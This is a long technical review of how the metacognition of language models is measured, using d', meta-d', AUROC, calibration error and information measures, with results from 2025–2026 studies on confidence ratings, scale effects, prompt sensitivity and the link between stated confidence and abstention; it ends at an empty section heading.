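The limit comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability to distinguish two things from their tendency to favour one answer. Suppose a model reads a sentence and has to decide whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. In the theory, each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence $x$ for a deletion. The evidence is noisy, so an intact sentence sometimes seems to lack a word. For both intact and altered sentences, $x$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the curve for altered sentences is centred a distance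 $d'$ ("d prime") higher. The model answers "deleted" whenever $x$ exceeds a cut-off $c$, called the criterion.

Nobody needs to observe $x$ to estimate these quantities. Two proportions are enough: the hit rate, which is how often the model answers "deleted" for altered sentences, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often it does so for intact ones. Then

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\bigl[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\bigr],$$

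where $z$ turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a $d'$ of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0. If the same model became readier to answer "deleted", it might have 93% hits and 31% false alarms. Its accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%, but its $d'$ would still be 2, because only the criterion has moved.

Choosing between "deleted" and "intact" is the first-order judgement, which psychologists call "type 1", and rating one's confidence in that choice is the second-order or "type 2" judgement. $d'$ measures ability at the first-order judgement.

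### From d′ to meta-d′

An ideal self-monitor would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answer. The further $x$ lies from the criterion, on either side, the higher the rating. Suppose it gives a "high" rating whenever that distance exceeds $t$. With a neutral criterion, and with $\Phi$ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the theory predicts these shares of high ratings:

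$$\text{among right answers: } \frac{\Phi(d'/2 - t)}{\Phi(d'/2)}, \qquad \text{among wrong answers: } \frac{\Phi(-d'/2 - t)}{\Phi(-d'/2)}.$$

Changing $t$ traces out the curve whose area is the AUROC. With finely graded ratings, an ideal self-monitor has an AUROC of 0.66 when $d'$ is 1 (69% accuracy on the task), 0.80 when $d'$ is 2 (84% accuracy) and 0.90 when $d'$ is 3 (93% accuracy). Its self-monitoring is perfect at all three levels, so the whole rise in AUROC comes from ability.

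Meta-d′ runs this calculation backwards, from the ratings to an ability:

1. Compute $d'$ and $c$ from the answers alone.
2. For each rating level, find the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers rated at least that high.
3. Work out the shares that ideal self-monitors of different abilities would produce, keeping their lean towards one answer the same as the model's.
4. Find the ability that fits the observed shares best. This is meta-d′.

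Meta-$d'$ is in the same units as $d'$, so dividing it by $d'$ gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the ratings are as informative as the model's ability allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence behind the decision is lost by the time of the rating.

Two hypothetical models rate each of their answers "high" or "low", and both give the high rating to 55% of their right answers and 31% of their wrong ones.

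| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| d′ | 1 | 2 |
| meta-d′ | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 0.5 |

The two models have the same AUROC, which is below 0.66 because a two-level scale produces many ties. The shares of 55% and 31% are exactly what an ideal self-monitor with a $d'$ of 1 would produce at $t = 0.8$, so Model A monitors itself as well as its ability allows. An ideal self-monitor with Model B's ability could have given high ratings to 76% of its right answers and still only 31% of its wrong ones, so Model B is a worse judge of its own answers than Model A, even though it is better at the task.

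### Results on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

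| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | Efficiency | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
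| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine efficiencies are below 1, but none is close to zero. GPT-5's AUROC is much higher when it judges sentiment (0.87) than when it tells speech from writing (0.73). Its efficiency is practically the same in both tasks, so the higher AUROC may only mean that the sentiment task is easier. The ranking of two results can also depend on the measure. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech and writing, but a lower efficiency.

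In a separate experiment without ratings, Servajean and Servajean warned the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became less likely to give that answer in all three tasks, as did the other two models in most cases. The criterion $c$ measures this kind of caution, which involves using uncertainty rather than reporting it.

Wang, Wu and colleagues had already computed a ratio of this kind for Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025). They converted eight sets of multiple-choice questions, from school mathematics to business ethics, into two-choice questions by pairing the right option with each wrong one. When the models stated their confidence, the average ratios were 0.25 for Llama 2, 0.32 for GPT-3.5 and 0.36 for GPT-4. When confidence was instead based on agreement among sampled answers, the ratios were 0.38, 0.60 and 0.72.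 Combinations of model and method with higher ratios tended to do better on a test of when to abstain.

Wang and colleagues' main evidence that their ratio separates self-monitoring from ability is that it hardly changed from one set of questions to another. This is weak evidence, since a measure that always gave the same number would also pass the test. The ratios are also surprisingly steady, with all of those for GPT-3.5's stated confidence between 0.319 and 0.328. In two tasks with 10,000 sentences each, Servajean and Servajean's 95% intervals for efficiency were still 0.10 to 0.24 wide. Unless Wang and colleagues' question sets were far larger, chance alone should have moved the ratios by more than 0.01.

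Their comparison with AUROC is also puzzling. They report a standard deviation across the eight sets equal to 73% of the mean, which is impossible if every AUROC lies between 0.5 and 1. Either AUROC was far below 0.5 on some sets, meaning that wrong answers usually got higher ratings than correct ones, or the calculation differs from the usual one.

### Open-ended answers

Most questions people ask chatbots don't have two options. If a model can answer "Jupiter", "Saturn" or anything else, there are no hits and false alarms from which to compute $d'$. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that if one treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options, $d'$ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli had made this mistake in an earlier version of the study.

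The replacement comes from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It measures how much a rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If the probability of being right is $p$, the uncertainty in bits is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain. In Dayan's worked example, a volunteer judged the tilt of a striped patch 998 times and was right 855 times, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about any one answer. The volunteer was right in 415 of 420 high-confidence answers (0.093 bits) and in 440 of 578 low-confidence ones (0.793 bits). On average, someone who knows the rating still has about 0.499 bits of uncertainty. The ratings have removed 0.094 bits, or 16% of the total.

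Cacioli computed this percentage for four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. The models answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 from the Natural Questions dataset at seven temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer, so these results concern token probability, not self-ratings.

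At the standard temperature, the confidence signal removed 30% of the uncertainty on trivia for base Llama, 26% for tuned Llama, 21% for Mistral and 15% for Gemma. For all four models, it was least informative about science and technology. Raising the temperature made the models less accurate, but the percentage barely changed for any model except base Llama. This is some evidence that a confidence signal can remain equally informative when accuracy changes.

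Earlier versions of the study also reported that the least accurate models had the most informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew this finding in July 2026 after discovering that the scoring software missed correct answers inside long sentences. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better scoring, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its rank for informativeness fell from first to third. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) still cites an earlier result of "fully inverted rankings", which readers should disregard.

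The percentage isn't a full substitute for efficiency, because it doesn't correct for ability. By Dayan's figures, an ideal self-monitor with a $d'$ of 1 removes only about 6% of the uncertainty, and a more able one removes more. Dayan also proposed dividing by what an ideal self-monitor of the same ability would achieve. This is similar to meta-$d'/d'$, but it requires a $d'$, which open-ended answers don't provide.

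### What selective answering is worth

One practical use of confidence is to answer only the questions where it is high. If a model drops a random half of its questions, its accuracy on the rest stays the same on average. If it drops the less confident half, its accuracy should rise, and by more when the confidence signal is more informative. Three of Cacioli's models illustrate this on trivia:

| | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 tuned | Gemma 2 |
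|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed | 30% | 26% | 15% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 47.8% | 58.4% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy on the most confident half | 74.0% | 82.8% | 80.1% |
| Share of the greatest possible gain | 55% | 59% | 47% |
| Cost of an error above which selection pays | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Gemma is the most accurate when the models answer every question, but tuned Llama is more accurate than Gemma when each model answers only the half it is most confident about. Someone who plans to discard doubtful answers could therefore choose the wrong model by comparing only accuracy on the full set of questions.

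The last row assumes that a right answer earns one point and a missing answer earns none. When base Llama selects half of 1,000 questions to leave unanswered, it loses 108 right answers and avoids 392 wrong ones. This raises its score if the penalty for each wrong answer is more than 108/392, or about 0.28 points. If the unanswered half were chosen at random, the penalty would have to exceed 0.92 points. For Gemma, the thresholds are 0.83 points with selection and 1.68 with a random half. Selective answering is therefore much more useful when someone may act on a wrong answer than when they can easily ignore it.

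Cacioli found that ranking the four models by uncertainty removed gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy gained (a Spearman correlation of 1, compared with 0.80 before the scoring correction). This is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24. AUROC also gave the same order, so it predicted the ranking by accuracy gained as well as the information measure did here. Base Llama also had the most room to improve, and its gain was a slightly smaller share of the maximum its accuracy allowed than tuned Llama's was.

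### Where the method goes wrong

The meta-d′ calculation assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) fitted curves of unequal width to the token probabilities of three of the same models. For base Llama, two ways of estimating the ratio of the widths gave 0.78 and 1.17, although they should agree if the curves are bell-shaped. The study used the faulty scoring software, so the exact numbers are doubtful. Even so, a language model's confidence may not have the shape the calculation assumes, and a poor fit can raise or lower the measured efficiency.

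Mixing easy and hard questions is a larger problem because it inflates efficiency as well as AUROC. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives the example of someone who sees a blank image half the time and an unmistakable one the other half. If this person rates their answers low for blank images and high for clear ones, no wrong answer has a high rating, so no finite meta-d′ fits and the efficiency is infinite.

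Rahnev and Fleming then showed a milder version of the effect in data from 31 people who had compared the contrast of striped patches. When the calculation included every contrast level instead of only the most common one, the average efficiency rose by 0.18, although $d'$ did not change significantly. Question sets for language models nearly always vary in difficulty, and the sentences in Servajean and Servajean's tasks surely did too. The efficiencies of 0.65 to 0.90 in that study may therefore be too high.

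The ratio of meta-d′ to $d'$ corrects for ability better than most alternatives. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on human data. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, meta-d′ rose by about 2.5 standard deviations, while the ratio fell by less than 0.2. Subtracting $d'$ from meta-d′ instead of dividing overcorrected. The ratio becomes unstable when $d'$ is small, so Rahnev recommends tasks with a $d'$ above 1, or about 69% accuracy. It is also a noisy way to compare individuals, with a test-retest reliability of only 0.42 when each person gave 400 answers per day.

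Another difficulty, common with language models, is that ratings can be stuck at the ceiling. If a model gives every answer the top rating, that rating covers 100% of its right answers and 100% of its wrong ones. An ideal self-monitor of any ability can produce the same result by setting $t$ to zero, so meta-d′ has no definite value. Rahnev excluded people who gave the same rating more than 85% of the time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies a similar screen to models and treats the data as insufficient if any cell of its table has fewer than five answers.

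When ratings are bunched but not identical, efficiency can greatly overstate how useful they are in practice. Mistral's AUROC for missing words was 0.55, close to guessing, but its efficiency was 0.69. With finely graded ratings, its meta-d′ of 0.86 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64. Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings on this task, so most pairs of a right and a wrong answer were probably ties. The few differences in its ratings were informative, and meta-d′ extrapolates from them to what a full scale might have shown. For deciding which answers to check, the relevant figure is 0.55, because only the actual ratings are available. Meta-d′ is useful for comparing scales, as *Rescaling confidence* (2026) does, because it partly compensates for a badly used scale.

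A high efficiency also doesn't prove that a model monitors itself, because its ratings may reflect only how hard each question would be for anyone. Servajean and Servajean therefore don't claim that the three models monitor themselves. Researchers have designed tests that avoid self-reports, partly for this reason.

Liu and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that confidence draws on information beyond what produced the answer, which would be striking in a language model. Rahnev warns against drawing that conclusion automatically, because mixing easy and hard questions can push the ratio above 1 by itself.

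## How much does the rating depend on how it is asked for?

Self-ratings depend on the wording of the request and the rating scale, so part of any AUROC or efficiency may be due to the request rather than the model. Most researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100, but models use very little of that range.

### Round numbers and the choice of scale

The March 2026 study *Rescaling confidence* covers six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible ratings, and its three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of the total. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, and about 79% of those answers were right.

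The study then varied the fineness of the scale. These are averages for the six models and a seventh, Llama 3 8B:

| Scale | meta-d′ | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

The scale from 0 to 20 gave the best meta-d′ for every model, on average 0.08 (about 5%) higher than the usual scale. This is a small gain in practice. For an ideal self-monitor, AUROC rises by 0.14 as $d'$ goes from 1 to 2, so a gain of 0.08 would raise AUROC by about 0.01.

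The coarse scales may also do badly partly because of how the study computed meta-d′. It split the ratings into "high" and "low" at a fixed fraction of the scale, either 0.9 or 0.95. On a scale from 0 to 5 or 0 to 10, only the top rating is above 0.9 of the scale, whereas on a scale from 0 to 100 every rating from 91 up is. Meta-d′ is also designed for two-choice tasks, and none of the three question sets is one. The efficiencies are therefore less reliable than the comparison between scales, across which accuracy hardly changed.

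Changing the scale's endpoints hurt the ratings more than changing how finely the scale was divided helped them. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence at all, the six models' average efficiency fell from 0.77 to 0.58. The models kept their ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. Starting the scale at 20 made almost no difference.

The models' strong preference for round numbers persisted on irregular scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 77% of the time, although only a fifth of the numbers on that scale qualify. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of each model's ratings fell clearly outside the range. Even ending the scale at 97 instead of 100 lowered every model's efficiency by 0.02. The study attributes these habits to how often round numbers appear in the text that models learn from.

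Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster changed its efficiency by only 0.01, and reversing the scale so that the lowest number meant certainty reduced it by 0.03. The advantage of the 0-to-20 scale was 0.03 under all three prompts and at all three temperatures tested, which is more consistent than one would expect from a thousand questions.

### What clustering does to ECE and AUROC

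Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two ratings. It rates 50 answers at 90%, and 40 of them are right. It rates the other 50 at 95%, and all of them are right. If the top bin for ECE includes ratings of exactly 90%, both groups fall into it. The bin's average confidence is 92.5% and its accuracy is 90%, so the ECE is 0.025. If a rating of exactly 90% belongs to the bin below, the two groups have separate gaps between confidence and accuracy of 10 and 5 points, and the ECE triples to 0.075 even though the answers and ratings are the same.

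The choice of bins also changes the expected calibration error (ECE) of real ratings. For GPT-5.2 on general knowledge, *Rescaling confidence* reports an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. On the scale from 0 to 20, where the ratings were more spread out, the two figures were 0.054 and 0.048.

Clustering limits AUROC through ties. In the example, the ten wrong answers have the same rating as 40 right ones, and each of those pairs earns only half a point, so the AUROC is 0.78. If a share $e$ of all answers is wrong and only a share $s$, no larger than $e$, has a rating below the top one, the AUROC cannot exceed

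$$\tfrac12 + \frac{s}{2e}.$$

If 40% of a model's answers are wrong and it gives 96% of its answers the top rating, its AUROC is at most 0.55, however well it could have ranked them on a scale it used fully. It reaches 0.55 if all its lower ratings go to wrong answers.

### Ratings stuck at the ceiling

Small models trained as assistants come close to this extreme. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, 1,000 trivia questions and told it to rate each answer with a percentage. Cacioli pre-registered the study, filing the plan before collecting the data. The model got 57.2% of the questions right but rated 97.7% of its answers at 95% or higher. Its AUROC was 0.554 on these questions and 0.535 on a multiple-choice set.

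If all the ratings at the ceiling had been identical, the AUROC on trivia could have been at most about 0.53, by the formula above. The actual value is slightly higher, so the model must have distinguished usefully between some ratings, such as 95% and 100%. The ratings were still far less informative than the spread of the model's token probabilities over the first word of the answer, which had an AUROC of 0.701. Classifiers that used the model's internal activity reached up to 0.837. Cacioli later trained the model to use low ratings as well, with mixed results.

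The companion study *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* found the same problem in seven other models. On 524 trivia questions, an average of 91.7% of their ratings were 95% or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50%. The AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. The few lower ratings still carried some information, since each question's average rating across the seven models correlated at 0.50 with the question's difficulty.

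The study also tried ten verbal classes like those of Kumaran and colleagues, but accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. This is weak evidence about verbal scales, because many of the models may not have given an answer. They were told to classify their confidence in "the answer above" but were not asked for one.

Not every language model has this ceiling, since the better models gave low ratings on ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions. But large models can have it too, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often rates its answers 100.

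### Asking again, and asking differently

Repeating a request word for word tests the most basic kind of reliability. Lin warns that this test is still needed at a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness, because tiny rounding differences and unannounced updates can still change a model's output. Kim and Kang (2026) ran a close approximation of this test in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They put five open-weight models' own answers back into the prompt and let each model write only the probability. The ratings held up well, with average confidence changing by no more than 0.022 in any combination of model and question set.

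Rewording the prompt matters more, especially rewording the request for confidence. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and others with 7 billion to 123 billion parameters. They first reworded the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and compared ratings only where the answer stayed the same. The standard deviation across rewordings averaged 1.4 percentage points. They then used seven versions of the confidence request, which differed in scale, in terms such as "certainty" or "probability", and in whether the model replied with a number or a phrase. The standard deviation rose to 8.7 points.

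These averages hide some very large swings. Asked which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters answered titanium under all ten versions of the instruction to answer, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, changed the format completely. Five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. Before collecting data, the researchers had set a rank correlation of 0.60 between formats as the minimum for treating them as measures of the same thing. The actual correlations were:

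| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and decision to answer | −0.07 |
| Label and decision to answer | 0.25 |

Under those rules, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had rated their confidence at 90 or higher. The agreement is poor partly because 87% of the numerical ratings were at least 90, and so little variation limits how strongly they can correlate with anything else. Even so, passing on those questions is inconsistent with the ratings the models gave.

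Leading models do better, at least when the change is mild. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated their answers to 100 questions under two similar wordings of the request, and the ratings from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. By the square-root rule for unreliable measures, a reliability of 0.84 would allow a correlation with correctness of up to 0.92, while 0.13 would allow at most 0.36. But two near-identical sentences are a much easier test than three different formats, and Meyer and colleagues found that rewording could move some of a recent model's answers across a threshold.

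Ratings can also change too little when the answer changes. Xia and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and found that the ratings of answers with different meanings differed by only 0.03 to 0.08 more than the ratings of answers with the same meaning, depending on the question set. With P(True), they differed by 0.18 to 0.28 more.

Kim and Kang saw similar behaviour when they supplied the answers themselves. The reference answer received on average only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 46% of pairs the two answers received the same rating, and in 22% the wrong answer received the higher one. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted spelling of a correct answer with the standard one raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average difference between the reference and wrong answers.

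### Pressure in conversation

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracks models' confidence in an answer, rated from 0 to 5, through several rounds of attempts to talk them out of it. When a model gave in, its confidence had usually fallen over the preceding rounds, and models were more likely to change answers that they had rated low at the start. The ratings therefore partly predicted how firmly a model would hold to its answer.

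Asking models to state their confidence with each answer made them give in to persuasion more easily in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the score for resisting persuasion fell by 6 to 25 points. Psychologists have found the opposite in people, whose attitudes become harder to change when they express them repeatedly.

A remark in the prompt can shift a rating. Zhang and colleagues found that criticism, approval and irrelevant cues all raised stated confidence and made it less closely related to token probability.

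### Effort, ability and other questions

"How confident are you?" may be the wrong question to ask a model. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) draws on a psychological theory that divides self-evaluation into several parts. After each answer, 12 models rated seven things from 1 to 10: effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to their goals and, always last, confidence. The 38 tasks included coding, chess puzzles, translation and moral judgement.

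Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure best, with high effort suggesting a wrong answer. On average, the best single rating had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence did. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because the best of the seven ratings was chosen after the results were known. But when Bhattacharyya and colleagues added each rating in turn to a statistical model that already contained confidence, effort improved the predictions most. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added almost nothing.

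Effort was most informative for problems that required reasoning, while confidence and ability did better when the model only had to recall a fact. Effort may be less informative for recall because a model can recall a wrong date as easily as a right one. Pooling easy and hard tasks makes any rating that tracks difficulty more predictive, but effort and ability remained largely predictive after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of each task's difficulty.

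A better way of asking for confidence can close the gap between confidence and other self-ratings in some models. For GPT-5.2 mini, the ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89 on a subset of the tasks. Confidence reached 0.88 when the model rated each step of its solution, and 0.89 when it gave four guesses with a probability for each. In the two open-weight models tested this way, the effort rating still had a much higher AUROC than confidence.

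Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort ratings were better calibrated than confidence ratings. This finding is harder to interpret, because an effort of 3 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. They had to convert the ratings to probabilities first, so the result depends partly on the conversion.

In another experiment, the models considered one or more of these questions before deciding whether to attempt a hard task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. Of the answers it chose to give, 35.2% were right when it had first considered its confidence, and 39.4% when it had first considered the effort required. For GPT-5.2 mini the two figures were nearly the same (45.6% and 45.7%), and for Llama 3.3 70B accuracy was slightly lower after considering effort than after considering confidence.

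Ranking avoids the ceiling because a model can't put every item first. Deshpande, Cerezci and colleagues (2026), in *Have (A)I Seen this Before?*, had models judge their knowledge of 15 topics in three ways: scoring each topic, for example from 1 to 5; ranking all the topics; and comparing each topic with others for which experts had already estimated the models' knowledge. The comparisons agreed best with the experts' estimates for the remaining topics, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 1.0. Ranking came second and scoring last.

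The third method had an advantage because the comparison topics brought in some of the experts' own judgement. Fifteen topics is also a small sample, and the experts' estimates are not a test of what the models could answer. Even a perfect ranking would show which topic a model knows best but not whether it knows that topic well enough to be useful.

### Recalibration after the fact

One reply to all this is that the raw numbers don't matter. If answers rated 100% turn out to be right 79% of the time on a set of labelled questions, software can replace 100% with 79% from then on. This works well for calibration. Xia and colleagues tested a standard version called Platt scaling, which fits two constants, on token probabilities:

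| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Natural Questions | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| PopQA | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| SciQ | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The AUROC stayed the same in every row because rescaling the ratings without changing their order doesn't affect it. A more flexible correction could raise the AUROC by reordering the ratings if, for example, answers rated 95% were right more often than those rated 100%. But no correction based on the rating alone can separate two answers with the same rating. About a fifth of the answers corrected from 100% to 79% are still wrong, and a reader can't tell which ones from the rating.

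Ghosh and colleagues tested self-ratings after such a correction on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. The corrected self-ratings had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for sample agreement, so they looked better calibrated. But their Brier score was worse, at 0.171 against 0.147. Stating 28% for every answer would score 0.202. Their resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies between groups of answers with different ratings, was half that of sample agreement. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, no corrected self-rating exceeded 50%, so a system that released only answers rated more likely right than wrong would have released none.

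A correction also has to match the prompt. Kim and Kang found that the same answers had an average token probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 in the prompt that had produced them. A correction fitted in one context did not work in the other. Self-ratings also shift with the request, so anyone who recalibrates them should collect labelled answers with the exact prompt, scale and model version that the finished system will use.

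## What inside the model does the rating report?

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence is only weakly related to its token probabilities, so the model isn't simply reporting how probable its words were. It might instead be judging the answer separately, or indicating how readily it would keep that answer. In 2026, researchers investigated this by comparing ratings with what models later did and by examining the computations inside open-weight models.

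### Correctness and commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, adapted a task that neuroscientists use with rodents. The animal judges which of two smells dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start again. In the version for language models, each step is a separate request:

1. The model answers a question. Kumaran records the probability of the chosen option, rescaled on other questions so that it matches accuracy as well as possible.
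2. The model sees the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, with one of ten phrases or a number from 0 to 100.
3. The model sees the question and answer once more and decides whether to commit, which means showing the answer to a (fictitious) user, or to abstain, which means replying "I don't know".

Nothing in the first two requests mentions the third. Each confidence signal can therefore be tested as a predictor of two outcomes on the same questions: whether the answer was right, and whether the model later committed to it. Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

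$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model kept had a higher rating than one it withheld. If it is higher than the AUROC for correctness, the rating predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered questions without writing out any reasoning. Each took a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA (a set of factual questions) and part of MMLU-Pro (a harder set on science and mathematics), which gave eight combinations of model and question set.

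| | Rating in phrases | Rating in numbers | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.53–0.65 | 0.50–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Median decision–truth gap | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Combinations with a gap above 0.05 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 8 |

The gaps for numbers leave out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where almost every rating was 100.

In every combination, the model withheld a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. But it also withheld many right answers. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones. This caution was partly due to the prompt for the third step, which included a warning that some questions had no correct option. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps between wrong and right answers followed much the same pattern.

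### Could a truthful rating produce the same gap?

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that ratings measure something other than correctness. Suppose a model with perfectly calibrated ratings rates 50 answers at 80%, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 40%, of which 20 are right. It then withholds every answer rated below 50%. The ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but their AUROC for correctness is only 0.71. The gap is 0.29, well above the medians in the table, even though the ratings are calibrated and the model uses them sensibly.

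Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In one, the rating is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when it falls below a threshold. In the other, the rating also contains a readiness to commit that has nothing to do with correctness. The test uses token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness, since it was the best predictor of correctness in these models. Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts the rating from token probability and keeps what is left over:

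$$\text{remainder} = \text{rating} - (a + b \times \text{token probability}).$$

On the threshold account, Kumaran argues, the remainder is only noise and should predict neither outcome. If the rating contains a readiness to commit, the remainder should still predict abstention but not correctness. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from token probability the part that the rating predicts. These are the median AUROCs for ratings in phrases:

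| | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, with token probability removed | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, with rating removed | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of the rating predicted abstention in all eight combinations, but overall it was no better than chance at identifying right answers. The remainder of the token probability predicted both abstention and right answers. On SimpleQA, controlling for question difficulty made almost no further difference.

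This is good evidence that ratings don't predict abstention merely because they contain accurate information that token probability lacks. But a rating could still report the model's estimate of correctness, based on a bad cue. Suppose every answer has a 60% chance of being right and a token probability of 60%. The model rates answers containing a familiar name at 80% and the rest at 40%, although familiarity makes no difference to whether they are right. If it withholds answers rated below 50%, the part of the rating that token probability doesn't explain will perfectly predict which answers it withholds, but won't help predict which are correct.

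When a model acts on its rating, any error in the rating carries over to the decision, so noise in the rating can help predict the decision. It would predict nothing only if it affected the rating alone. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the component that the rating and the decision share.

In several combinations, the remainder (the rating minus the part that token probability predicts) had an AUROC for correctness below 0.5, with a minimum of 0.40. Kumaran takes this reversal as further evidence against the threshold account, but it could also occur because many answers share the same rating. Among those answers, the ones with the highest token probability have the lowest remainder and are also the most likely to be right.

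The prompts may also have strengthened the link between ratings and decisions. The requests for the rating and the decision begin with the same sentence and include the same finished answer, whereas token probability is measured as the model writes the answer. Because the model rates and decides in nearly the same context, the two judgements could easily share mistakes.

On either account, a model's high rating of an answer and its decision to answer rather than decline are not independent signs that the answer is right. Software that requires both before releasing an answer therefore provides less assurance than two independent checks would.

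### Models that reason first

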